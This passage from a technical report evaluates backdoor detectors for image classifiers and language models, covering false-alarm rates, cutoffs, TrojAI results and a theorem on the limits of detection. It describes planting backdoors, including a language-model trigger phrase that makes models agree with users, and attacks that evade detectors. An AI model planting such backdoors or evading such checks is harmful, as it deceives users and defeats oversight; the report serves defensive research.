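| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% |
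| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% |
| San Diego last-layer test | 64.08% | 11.43% |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 45.33% | 13.81% |
| MM-BD | 38.67% | 21.43% |

DFBScanner needs about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while *Neural Cleanse* would need more than 24 hours for a TinyImageNet model with 200 classes. The weak results of *Neural Cleanse* and MM-BD show that labelled models can't make a detector accurate if its score contains too little information about the backdoor. The comparison left out MNTD and the litmus patterns, so it doesn't show whether reading the last layer works better than learning queries.

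The false-alarm rate of 0.95% is probably too low. It is based on 2 false alarms among 210 clean models, which Yu and colleagues took from a collection of 382. On the full collection, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of 4,320 backdoored models but flagged 16 clean ones, or 4.19%. The 172 clean models left out of the smaller test therefore produced 14 of the 16 false alarms. If the 210 models had been chosen at random, a split this uneven would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The false-alarm rate also varied by dataset, from none of 22 models for MNIST to 9 of 126 for CIFAR-10.

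The choice of indicators mattered less than one might expect from the size of the labelled set. With all 62 indicators, DFBScanner still detected 95.92% of the backdoored models in the smaller test and flagged 4.23% of the clean ones. It did worse on networks that end in several fully connected layers, where some traces of the backdoor don't reach the last layer. For a small network of this kind on CIFAR-10, it detected only 66% of the backdoored models.

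An attacker who knows how DFBScanner works can avoid detection by training a clean model first, then freezing its last layer and planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. DFBScanner detected 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the traffic-sign models backdoored this way. The attack lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points and the trigger's success rate by 8 to 9 points, which may be acceptable to the attacker if the trigger worked almost every time before.

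### The cost of the training models

Nearly all of a meta-classifier's computation happens before the first scan. For MNIST, Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each of 4,096 shadow models and 125 seconds to train the meta-classifier, or about 14 hours in total on one graphics card. Each scan then took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*. MNTD therefore saves time only if the defender scans more than about 860 models for the same task. With 256 shadow models, that number falls to about 56.

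MNIST classifiers are tiny, and total training time grows with the time needed to train each model. If each model took an hour, training 4,096 of them would occupy one GPU for 171 days, and a new task would require a new set. Wang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, object to shadow models because of this computation and because training them requires a relatively large number of clean images.

Some weight-based methods need fewer examples. Reese and colleagues report that the linear method with sorting reached an AUC above 95% on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, after training on just 20 models. Yu and colleagues cut the number of backdoored models used to configure DFBScanner from two to one for each combination of attack, architecture and dataset. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%.

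A platform that already hosts many models for the same task may not need to train shadow models. Yu and colleagues simulated such a platform by mixing one to three backdoored models into each group of 11 to 25 clean ones with the same architecture and dataset. They had no labels to set the cutoff or calculate the average clean scores, so they compared the models with one another and flagged those that were unusually dissimilar to the rest. With three backdoored models per group, this method caught 51 of the 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. It relies on most of the hosted models being clean, and it is unclear from the description whether labelled models were still used to help choose the indicators.

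## When the reference models do not resemble the model under test

A platform can compare the models it hosts with one another, but a buyer with a single model has to rely on reference models, which may differ from it in two ways. The supplier may have trained a clean model with a recipe that none of the clean reference models share, and the scanner flags it because it differs from them. Or an attacker may have planted a kind of backdoor that none of the trojaned reference models contain, and the scanner misses it.

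A modest difference in training can make a cutoff unreliable. Suppose the scores of clean reference models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff allows 5% false alarms. If the supplier's training recipe raises the scores of clean models by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%, and if it raises them by 2, the rate rises to 64%. A recipe that lowers scores by 1 reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but a backdoor that adds 3 to the score is caught only 64% of the time instead of 91%. Training more reference models with the same recipe as before doesn't help, because clean models from the supplier would still have a different score distribution.

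### Clean models with an unfamiliar training recipe

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a small example from language models. Its backdoored models agree with any answer the user suggests, right or wrong, if the question starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The detector compares the suspect model's fine-tuning weight changes with those of a clean fine-tuned model, without running the suspect model, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It converts each result to standard deviations above the average for pairs of clean models. The largest value is the model's score, and the cutoff is the highest score among clean models kept out of those averages.

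The cutoff worked as long as all the models shared one training recipe. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the cutoff and were wrongly flagged. This is likely because the detector uses the difference between two models. Changes common to all fine-tuned models mostly cancel out in that difference when both models have changed by similar amounts, but the two trained at the lower rate had changed too little for this to happen.

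The fix is to rescale the suspect model's weight changes to the median size among clean models before taking the difference. This cut the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the same run. The score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the cutoff to 11 times. With only six clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still 39%, even though none were flagged. Rescaling also corrects only the size of the weight changes, so it may not help with a training recipe that alters their pattern.

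In the same experiments, clean fine-tuned models varied more for some base models than for others. The size of their weight changes stayed within 5% of the median for SmolLM2, but ranged from 60% to 127% of the median for Qwen2.5. A tolerance learned on SmolLM2 would reject clean versions of Qwen2.5.

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a cutoff that transferred much better. It studies vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, with backdoors that replace one word with another, such as "person" with "dog". The detector blurs clean pictures with noise and adjusts the model's word choices to encourage hallucinations, meaning words for things the picture doesn't show. A backdoored model tends to hallucinate the attacker's word repeatedly. The score is the share of the most frequent hallucinated word minus the share of the second most frequent.

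The team set the cutoff at 0.023, using one model family and one kind of attack. Setting it separately for each of the 18 combinations of three model families and six attacks would have given values between 0.018 and 0.027. Within one family, using a cutoff set on a different attack reduced the number of correct verdicts by at most two out of 48. For one of the attacks, the team also swapped cutoffs between families, and accuracy did not change. At the 0.023 cutoff, the detector flagged 5 of 72 clean models, or 7%.

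This is not evidence that training recipes don't matter, for two reasons. First, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the clean and poisoned models of each family in exactly the same way, so that any difference in score would come from the backdoor. They therefore tested new model families and new attacks, but not a clean model with an unusual learning rate. Second, the score is a difference between two shares of the model's output, which has the same scale in every model, while the size of a weight change depends directly on how the developer trained the model.

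Neither result concerns trigger norms in image classifiers. The nearest equivalent of the rescaling would be to divide a classifier's trigger norms by their median, but this can't correct for a training recipe that makes one class easier to reach than the others. A direct test would train clean traffic-sign classifiers at several learning rates, set a cutoff using the models trained at one rate, and count how many of the classifiers cross it.

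The closest evidence on image classifiers comes from MNTD, the meta-classifier that judges a model by its outputs on ten optimised pictures. The experiment used dog-and-cat classifiers with six architectures. For each architecture, the meta-classifier was trained only on shadow models of the other five, and its AUC was between 81% and 90%. Each AUC was measured on 16 clean and 16 trojaned models, so its standard error is about 6 to 8 percentage points. There is no matched result to show how much the unfamiliar architecture lowered the AUC.

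In a second test, the team changed the data instead, training shadow models for CIFAR-10 on ten roughly corresponding classes from TinyImageNet. The AUC fell from 92% to 83% for patch triggers and from 95% to 94% for blended ones. For handwritten digits, training the shadow models on a different collection of digits lowered the AUC by about a point or less.

These results are encouraging, but AUC doesn't measure whether a cutoff set on the shadow models still works on an unfamiliar architecture. If that architecture raised the scores of all its models equally, clean and trojaned, the AUC would stay the same while the cutoff flagged far too many clean models.

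### Attacks missing from the shadow models

The MNTD evaluation also included attacks that the shadow models did not cover. Every trojaned shadow model had a single target class and either a small square trigger or a faint pattern over the whole picture. The new attacks used larger shapes such as a heart or an apple, made the model label each class as the next one in the list, changed the weights directly instead of poisoning the data, or planted the backdoor before a user fine-tuned the model for a new task. The table gives the AUC, with familiar patch triggers in the first row for comparison.

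| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small patches, as in the shadow models | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Five new trigger shapes | 96.7% to 99.9% | 89.4% to 97.6% |
| Every class sent to the next | 99.95% | 98.6% |
| Backdoor added directly to the weights | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| Backdoor planted before fine-tuning | 99.1% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the unfamiliar attacks were easier to detect than the familiar patches. The meta-classifier apparently learned something more general from the shadow models than the particular triggers they contained.

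Xiang and colleagues got a very different result when they compared MNTD with UMD, their detector for attacks with several source and target classes. They chose MNTD's cutoff after seeing the scores, setting it to flag 5% of clean models overall, so the comparison should favour MNTD if anything. The next table gives the detection rates, most of them based on 20 trojaned models each.

| Dataset | MNTD, every class sent to one target | MNTD, several random pairs of classes | MNTD, random all-to-all | UMD, average over all attacks |
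|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 25% to 65% | 0% | 91% |
| Traffic signs | 25% | 15% | 0% | 91% |
| Imagenette | 55% | 30% to 50% | 40% | 85% |

In the random all-to-all attack, one trigger makes the model classify images from each class as a different class, and the attacker chooses the mapping between classes at random. MNTD detected none of the 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored this way, although its developers had reported an AUC of 98.6% for an all-to-all attack on the same dataset.

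Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. MNTD's own result for patches on CIFAR-10 is an AUC of 92%. If clean and trojaned scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, that AUC corresponds to a detection rate of about 63% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Catching 9 of 20 models gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 68%, which includes 63%, so the two results for a single target class don't contradict each other.

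A difference in architecture may explain the rest of that gap. Xiang and colleagues trained their shadow models with MNTD's published code, then tested the meta-classifier on ResNet-18 models that were about 93% accurate, compared with 61% for the original CIFAR-10 classifiers. They attribute the weak results to the meta-classifier generalising poorly from the shadow models' architecture to ResNet-18. MNTD's own results on unfamiliar architectures support this explanation, since AUCs of 81% to 90% correspond to detection rates of about 35% to 56%.

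The all-to-all result is harder to explain. By the same conversion, an AUC of 98.6% should give a detection rate of about 93%, but MNTD missed all 20 models. A detector that flagged models at random 5% of the time would also miss all 20 in about a third of such tests, so there is no sign that MNTD detected this attack.

Xiang and colleagues included only single-target attacks in the shadow models and argue that no set of shadow models could cover every way an attacker could reassign classes. With ten classes, an attacker can leave each class alone or send it to any of the nine others. That allows about ten billion assignments, of which only ten send all the other classes to a single target. But MNTD's developers had also used only single-target shadow models, so that choice alone can't account for the failure.

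The attacks also differed. The original all-to-all test sent each class to the next, whereas Xiang and colleagues assigned target classes at random. Half of their triggers were a faint X that changed pixels along the diagonals by only 2% of the brightness range. They poisoned about 6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, near the bottom of the 5% to 50% range in the original experiments. The faint X can't be the whole explanation, because MNTD also missed the ten models with an ordinary 3 × 3 patch. Since the architecture, triggers, class assignment and amount of poisoning all changed, it is unclear why MNTD detected none of the backdoored models.

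### Detectors tuned to one TrojAI round

TrojAI's evaluators tested the contest entries for the same weakness. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all covered image classification, and the evaluators ran the detectors submitted to each round on the models from the other two. The rounds differed in their backdoors and in other ways, such as the use of adversarial training, so the clean models also differed from those in a detector's own round.

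A detector that did well in its own round usually did worse on others. The San Diego team's round 3 entries did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and SRI's round 4 entries did well on that round but not on the earlier ones. The exception was a team from Purdue and Rutgers, whose later detectors worked on more rounds. Some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, although none of its round 3 entries had worked well on round 4. The evaluators count this as a success for the programme because teams that had seen more kinds of models could build more general detectors.

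The comparison uses cross-entropy rather than AUC, so a detector with a high loss on another round may still have ranked that round's models fairly well and only needed a new cutoff. The results therefore show that the entries didn't transfer as submitted, but not which of the two mismatches caused this.

The evaluators also compared each round 4 entry's results on three sets of models: the teams' training models, the test models behind the public ranking, and a holdout set for the best entries. Three early entries from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the others, and it was the first to reach the target for the round. SRI's final entry showed a similar shift. Entries did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout set, so the teams had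 apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

The test and holdout models came from the same generator as the training models. A detector that does well on them has learned more than its training examples, but it may still fail on models built with a different recipe. There are also far too many possible recipes to sample thoroughly. The evaluators estimate that the settings they selected for round 4 allow about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse around 300.

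Detectors that analyze weights directly seem to depend most on reference models that closely match the model under test. TrojAI found that these detectors work best on smaller models with a reference set, and language models show a similar pattern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion, and whose cutoffs did not carry over.

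### Why no detector can cover every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a larger or more varied reference set can't completely solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. In the paper's setting, a developer trains a model on N examples. It is equally likely that all of them are clean or that an attacker has replaced a share γ with poisoned ones, and the detector has to decide which case occurred. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its missed-backdoor rate, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

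They define four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

| Detector | Information about the model | Information about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model | Some clean examples |
| Type 1 | The whole training set | Some clean examples |
| Type 2 | The whole training set | The exact distribution of clean examples |
| Type 3 | The whole training set | The exact distributions of clean and poisoned examples |

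The defender in this report is Type 0, with only the model and a few clean pictures. Any Type 0 detector can be turned into a Type 1 detector with the same error, because someone who has the training set can train the model and then run the Type 0 detector on it. A Type 1 detector can likewise be turned into a Type 2 detector, because someone who knows the clean distribution can draw as many clean examples from it as the Type 1 detector needs. So if a task is impossible for Type 2, it is also impossible for the defender here. A Type 3 detector can do anything Type 2 can, because it can ignore the poisoned distribution.

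For Type 3, the best method is a standard statistical test that compares how likely the training set is under each of the two distributions. Even this test fails if clean and poisoned examples are nearly identical, so Pichler and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. When β is small, clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap, which should make detection easy.

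It is easy only for a detector that knows what poisoned examples look like. Let |X| be the number of different examples that could possibly occur. If a Type 2 detector is to keep its error at or below α for every permitted pair of distributions, the size of the training set must satisfy

N ≥ ½ · log(2α) + √( ¼ · (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/(2α)) )

For large |X|, the right-hand side is roughly √(β|X| · log(1/(2α))). If |X| is infinite, no finite training set is large enough, and the detector does no better than guessing against at least one attack.

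A constructed example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from |X| possibilities, and poisoned ones only from a secret subset containing a fraction β of them. The distance between the two distributions is then 1 − β. As long as no example repeats, a detector that doesn't know the subset can't tell a poisoned training set from a clean one, because both are lists of distinct, apparently random examples. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when the training set has around √(β|X|) examples.

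A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so |X| is 256 to the power of 3,072. For an error of at most 10% with β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10^3697 pictures, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Even for black-and-white handwritten digits, the minimum is 10^116. Only very small tables of data, such as a classic set of flower measurements, can meet the bound. Collecting more clean pictures would not help, because a Type 2 detector is already given their exact distribution.

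A second theorem guarantees that detection can work when there are few possible examples. With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and β = 0.001, about 27,000 training examples are enough for an error of at most 10%.

The impossibility result mainly limits the detection rate. An error of 50% means the false-alarm rate and the missed-backdoor rate add up to 100%. If a defender holds false alarms at 5% whatever the clean data look like, there is some attack that the detector misses about 95% of the time.

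Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker or the data, explicitly or implicitly. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that a small patch makes the model assign the target label to most images. UMD assumes that a trigger works for more than one pair of classes. MNTD assumes that a new attack will affect a model's outputs much as the simulated attacks do.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all clean distributions and all attacks, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works well against a particular family of attacks. Pichler and colleagues point to the successful detectors in the literature. Real photographs are a tiny, highly structured part of the 256^3072 possible pictures, nearly all of which look like random noise. The theorem also defines a backdoor by the training data and doesn't require the resulting model to respond to a trigger. A buyer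 has an easier task, since a poisoned training set does the buyer little harm if it leaves no usable trigger in the model.

Restricting the possible data and attacks can remove the obstacle. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a detector can learn from clean examples alone to recognise data from a different source, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can come as close as desired to the error of a Type 3 detector. This result requires access to the training set, so it gives no guarantee for a scanner that has only the model.

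An attacker who knows what a detector assumes can look for an attack that violates the assumption. Pichler and colleagues built such an attack against a detector that reduces each training example to a single number and tests whether these numbers have the expected distribution. The attacker moves the poisoned examples only in directions that leave this distribution unchanged. With half of the 150 training examples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and did not flag the data, although the poisoning had changed the classifier's decisions.

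*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a similar attack on a language-model backdoor detector, which outputs the word most likely to belong to the trigger. The attacker adds the detector's measurement of the trigger to the training objective as a penalty. The detector identified a correct trigger word for both backdoors when they were trained without the penalty, but for neither when they were trained with it, at any of four penalty strengths. The trigger still worked every time with the penalty, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same.

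## What reported scores say about a scanner in use

Even a scanner whose assumptions fit the attack needs a cutoff. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the cutoff is useless. Suppose clean traffic-sign classifiers have an average anomaly index of 3 because one sign is easy to trigger, and trojaned ones average 5. If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is 99.8%, but the default cutoff of 2 flags 98% of the clean models. A cutoff of 4 would flag 2% of them and still catch 98% of the trojaned ones, but a defender can find that out only by scanning models known to be clean.

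### Equal AUCs with different detection rates

The AUC also equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. False-alarm rates below 1% therefore contribute at most one percentage point to it, even though these may be the only rates that a store scanning thousands of models can tolerate. The next table describes three invented scanners, each with an AUC of 90%.

| How the scores fall | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 10% false alarms |
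|---|---|---|
| One clean model in ten has a natural trigger and outscores every trojaned model, and the other clean models score below all trojaned ones | 0% | 100% |
| Clean and trojaned scores follow normal distributions with the same spread | 30% | 70% |
| 80% of trojaned models outscore every clean one, and the rest look clean | 80% | 82% |

To keep false alarms at 1% in the first row, the defender has to set the cutoff above most of the clean models with natural triggers, which also puts it above every trojaned model. The third scanner would be far more useful to a store, but someone comparing the scanners by AUC would have no reason to prefer it.

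Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Some combinations of detector and attack had a high AUC but a low detection rate at a strict cutoff. The cutoffs also transferred badly. The team set them to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of harmless instructions, but one detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the language model.

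*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar drift for a backdoor detector that monitors a language model in use. The detector's score is a rate that drops when a prompt contains the trigger. On clean prompts, the rate averaged about 0.68 for one collection of texts and 0.83 for another, so a cutoff that suits one can be badly wrong for the other. The AUC still ranged from 87% to 100% across four collections.

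Both detectors classify prompts, so a defender can correct the cutoff by collecting more clean prompts. Correcting the cutoff of a scanner that checks image classifiers requires more clean models.

### TrojAI's cross-entropy score

Unlike the AUC, TrojAI's original measure depended on the actual numbers a detector produced. For each model, the detector output a probability p that the model had a trojan. The loss was −ln p if the model was trojaned and −ln(1 − p) if it was clean, and the ranking used the average loss over all models. For a clean model, the loss was 2.3 at p = 90%, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. According to Reese and colleagues, teams soon learned to clip their probabilities to keep them away from 0 and 1.

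The measure rewards calibrated probabilities. Suppose that a detector states the same p for a group of models, and that a share q of them are trojaned. Its average loss on the group is

−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the models are. The target in rounds 2 to 4 was 0.3465, which is half of that.

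A detector that classifies 89% of models correctly and always assigns 89% confidence to its verdict has a loss of about 0.3465. If it gave the same verdicts with 99.9% confidence, its loss would be 0.76, which is worse than assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor. The AUC would be the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues report a real case of this kind for ABS, their trigger scanner. In round 2, ABS alone had an AUC of 74% but a loss of 0.685, hardly better than always answering 50%. In round 4, its AUC was 55% and its loss was 0.894. With EX-RAY added to filter out natural triggers, the loss was about 0.32 in each of the three rounds, which met the target, and the AUC was about 90%. Neither figure gives the false-alarm rate. The three invented scanners show that an AUC of 90% is compatible with a range of false-alarm rates, and the loss averages false alarms and missed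 backdoors together.

After TrojAI switched to AUC, teams no longer had to calibrate their scanners' probabilities, but a buyer still does. Even a well-calibrated entry would have needed adjusting for the buyer's models, because about half of TrojAI's test models were trojaned. With that split, a calibrated answer of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the models a buyer scans are trojaned, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

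### When trojaned models are rare

The same adjustment applies to a scanner that only gives a verdict. If a share π of the scanned models are trojaned, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flagged models that are trojaned is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 10 of 1,000 models are trojaned, a scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9 trojaned models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. About 15% of the roughly 59 flagged models are trojaned.

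*Neural Cleanse* would do much worse at the rates that Xiang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 in 2023. It flagged 55% of the models with an ordinary single-target backdoor and 40% of the clean ones. At these rates it would flag about 400 of the 1,000 models, and only 5 or 6 of those would be trojaned. That is 1.4%, compared with 1% if models were picked at random. A pass would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.75%. The 40% comes from only ten clean models, but even at the lower end of its confidence interval, just 4% of the flagged models would be trojaned.

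The next table applies the formula to this scanner and to others with measured rates.

| Scanner and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged models that are trojaned, if half of all models are | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, CIFAR-10 | 55% | 40% | 58% | 13% | 1.4% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 polygons | 92% | 39% | 70% | 21% | 2.3% |
| ABS with EX-RAY, same models | 72% | 3.4% | 95% | 70% | 17% |
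| DFBScanner, 210 clean models | 97% | 0.95% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| DFBScanner, all 382 clean models | 97% | 4.2% | 96% | 72% | 19% |

Differences that look minor on a balanced test can matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. DFBScanner reads the weights of a classifier's last layer. If half of the models are trojaned, almost the same share of its alarms are correct at either of its two false-alarm rates. If 1% are trojaned, half of its alarms are correct at the lower rate but only a fifth at the higher one. Adding EX-RAY to ABS removes more than a fifth of ABS's detections, but when 1% of models are trojaned, an alarm from the combination is over seven times as likely to be correct as one from ABS alone.

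The 1% share of models with backdoors is only an assumption, and a buyer with a specific reason to distrust a supplier has reason to assume a higher one. At 1%, a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is that low, the scanner's developers would have to scan about 330 clean models without a false alarm.

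Running a second scanner on the flagged models takes less work. If it had the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, a second alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 15% to 77%. But two scanners that search for small triggers can both raise a false alarm on the same natural trigger, so the second one should use a different kind of evidence.

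### Papers that leave out clean models

This arithmetic requires a false-alarm rate. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all papers on backdoor defences test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence wrongly flags a clean one.

A detector can score very well in such a test. Yang and colleagues reran BTI-DBF, a 2024 detector with a published detection accuracy of 100%, and found that it also flagged every clean model. They tried two cutoffs to reduce the false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the stricter cutoff still flagged 60% of the clean models, and its detection rate for a small patch backdoor was 12%, compared with 72% for the looser one. In the same experiments, *Neural Cleanse* detected every TinyImageNet model with a small patch backdoor but also raised an alarm in 90% of scans of clean models.

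*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Most did not discuss what happens when someone applies the defence to a clean model. More papers have covered this over the years, though often vaguely, and the review recommends that all of them do. Its count includes methods that remove backdoors or prevent them during training, where the harm to a clean model is usually lost accuracy rather than a false alarm, so it doesn't give the share of detection papers that omit false-alarm rates.

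Papers from 2025 and 2026 that compare detectors of backdoored models do better because they usually include clean models, though often only a few. Lelle used 4, Yang and colleagues trained 10 for each dataset, and Berta and colleagues had 14 in each pool. Yu and colleagues are an exception, with 382.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a method that identifies a suspected target class and then retrains the model to remove the backdoor. Most of its experiments assume that the model has a backdoor, but a later one applies the method to clean models because a real auditor wouldn't know which kind they had. The method raised 12 false alarms, a rate of 25%. The unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most. Two other repair methods that removed backdoors equally well lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. A false alarm from this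 method may therefore be tolerable for an owner who only wants to repair the model.

### What a scanner's report should state

A buyer needs to know the cutoff and how the developers chose it. Yu and colleagues found that the fixed cutoffs of *Neural Cleanse* and MM-BD were no longer the best when the architecture or dataset changed, so they retuned them for each combination. Their 13.81% false-alarm rate for *Neural Cleanse* therefore comes from a tuned cutoff, which a buyer can't reproduce without labelled models. If the developers set the cutoff on clean examples, they should also show how much the results depend on the number of examples. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, reports the detection rate at 5% false alarms for cutoffs based on 20, 30, 50 and 100 clean examples.

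The report should also state how many separately trained clean models the developers scanned. With the correction by Yang and colleagues, MM-BD raised 2 false alarms in 50 scans of ten clean CIFAR-10 models. If the scans were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0.5% to 14%. If both alarms came from the same model, the result is closer to one false alarm in ten models, which gives an interval from 0.3% to 45%.

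The false-alarm rate should also have a confidence interval and be measured on clean models that were not used to choose the cutoff. Kou and colleagues take this approach with their detector of backdoors in software agents. They measure the rate on separate clean data, report a Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains valid when errors are few, and check whether the target rate lies inside or above it. They also split the data by application, so that no application is used both to set the cutoff and to test it. For image classifiers, the equivalent would be to keep all models from one training recipe on the same side of the split, so that the measured rate includes the effect of an unfamiliar recipe.

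Evaluations should report the detection rate for each kind of attack separately, at the same cutoff. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend this for jailbreak detectors, with the AUC as a supplement, because an average can be high even when the detector almost always misses one kind of attack.

DFBScanner uses a cutoff tuned for each architecture and dataset on a separate set of labelled models. It falsely flagged 16 of 382 clean test models, a rate of 4.2% with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 6.7%. If 1% of scanned models are trojaned and the scanner detects 97% of them, that interval means between 13% and 29% of its alarms would be correct.
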